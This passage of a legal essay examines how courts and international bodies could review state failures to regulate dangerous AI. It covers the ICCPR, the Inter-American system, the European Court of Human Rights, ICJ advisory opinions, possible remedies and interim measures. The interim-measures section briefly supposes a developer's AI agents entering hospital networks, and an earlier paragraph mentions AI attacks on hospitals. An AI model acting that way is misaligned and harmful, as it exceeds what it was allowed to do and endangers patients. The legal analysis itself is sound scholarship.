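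Under Article 41 of the ICCPR, a state can complain to the Human Rights Committee that another state is violating the covenant if both have accepted the procedure, as the United States has. The committee tries to help the two governments reach a settlement. If they do not, it reports the facts and attaches their arguments, without deciding who is right. No state is known to have used the procedure, and a government that used it against the United States would have to be ready for retaliation, though it might still benefit from the publicity.

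People in the United States can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which applies the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man to states that have not ratified the American Convention. TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* describes a regional hearing the commission held on AI. The commission can only make recommendations, however, and in 2006 it declined to process a petition from Inuit people about American greenhouse gas emissions. American courts can bind the government, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence.

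Britain's Human Rights Act excludes claims about a failure to introduce or pass a bill. The nurse could ask a British court to review how ministers use their existing powers, but not to rule that the lack of an AI bill violates Article 2. That gap may help her at the European Court of Human Rights, because applicants need not try their national courts first if those courts cannot provide a remedy. A complaint to the European Court by a well-chosen British association is the most realistic route to a binding judgment.

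That judgment would not apply to the American companies' main laboratories. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a foreign government whose hospitals were attacked could sue either country there only with that country's consent.

An advisory opinion requires neither a state's consent nor a claimant who qualifies as a victim. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice what states must do about dangerous AI. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, but it would oppose the request. In September 2026 President Trump told the assembly that his country "totally rejects" international control of the technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for mandatory safety measures (UNN,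 2026, *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI*). Those countries might sponsor a request, but they would need the votes of many more.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can issue an advisory opinion at the request of one state. Argentina obtained *Advisory Opinion 31 of 2025* (2025), on the right to care, this way, and the court received 129 written submissions. In December 2024 Guatemala asked whether there is a human right to democracy. *A Human Right to Democracy in the Inter-American System?* (Cabrera, 2025) examines that question. A country such as Chile or Colombia could ask about AI and the right to life, and refer to the American Declaration so that the answer also concerned the United States. The question would have to be general, because the court may refuse a request that is really a dispute with another state.

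Requesting an advisory opinion from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights is probably the easiest way to get an international court to consider the question. Authorities within the Inter-American system must take the court's interpretations into account, as Lexxion notes. Judges elsewhere might also use the opinion. IGSD's *Judicial Responses to the Advisory Opinion* (2026) tracks national decisions that have drawn on the three recent climate opinions. For advocates, the risk is that the court could answer cautiously and governments' lawyers would then quote that answer.

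The Council of Europe's governments can ask the European Court for advisory opinions, but not about the content or scope of the rights in the Convention, including the right to life.

### What could a court order?

Most human rights judgments are declarations. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the Convention, may award compensation, and usually leaves the state to choose how to remedy the violation. In the Swiss climate case, the court did not prescribe a particular law. It left Switzerland to work out the measures with the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises how states carry out judgments. Two months after the judgment, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

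National courts can be more forceful, as in *Urgenda*, but they don't write laws either. In *Neubauer* the German judges gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out emissions cuts for the years after 2030, and it amended the law within months. A court could make a similar order on AI without deciding which models are safe. It might, for example, give a government eighteen months to create a regulator that can demand access to the most capable models.

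The separation of powers, the division of work between legislature, government and courts, explains this restraint. Regulating AI involves choices about jobs, defence and medical research that voters expect to influence. OpenAI made a similar argument when a man in Hawaii sued to keep its products out of the state until it could show they were safe. According to his article in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court dismissed a climate claim by 21 young people because it thought judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels.

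The European Court of Human Rights took a middle position in the Swiss case. It said that judges cannot replace the legislature, but that democracy is more than the will of the majority, and a policy that affects people's rights is also a matter of law.

A claimant who expects disaster soon would also want interim measures, which protect her while the case continues. The European Court grants them when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm, most often to stop a deportation. Extinction is irreparable, but a forecast that it could happen within ten years would not show that the risk is imminent. A leaked test report showing that a developer's AI agents were entering hospital networks might show this. Even then, the court would address its order to the state, which would need a legal power to stop the company. The court could more easily grant a modest request for the state to obtain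 and preserve the test results.

### When no court would remain

A strict rule that applicants must wait for the harm would prevent any court from ever hearing a claim about extinction, because no court would be left afterwards. Judicial review of this danger is therefore useful only beforehand. That conflicts with the European Court's usual practice of acting after harm has occurred. In the Swiss case, the Court described its function as "by definition reactive rather than proactive".

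The framework duty can allow a court to find a violation before anyone dies, because a state can breach the duty before any harm occurs. If a state must have a working system of supervision and has none, it is already in breach, and the court would be ruling on an existing violation. The claimant would still have to establish victim status and show that the danger is serious enough to require the system.

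In a case about extinction, judges should give little weight to the fact that no earlier prediction of catastrophe has come true, because no court would be left to hear a case after a correct prediction of extinction. They would still have to judge the evidence for the danger itself, because if they treated every such prediction as credible, anyone with a frightening theory could demand a change in national policy.
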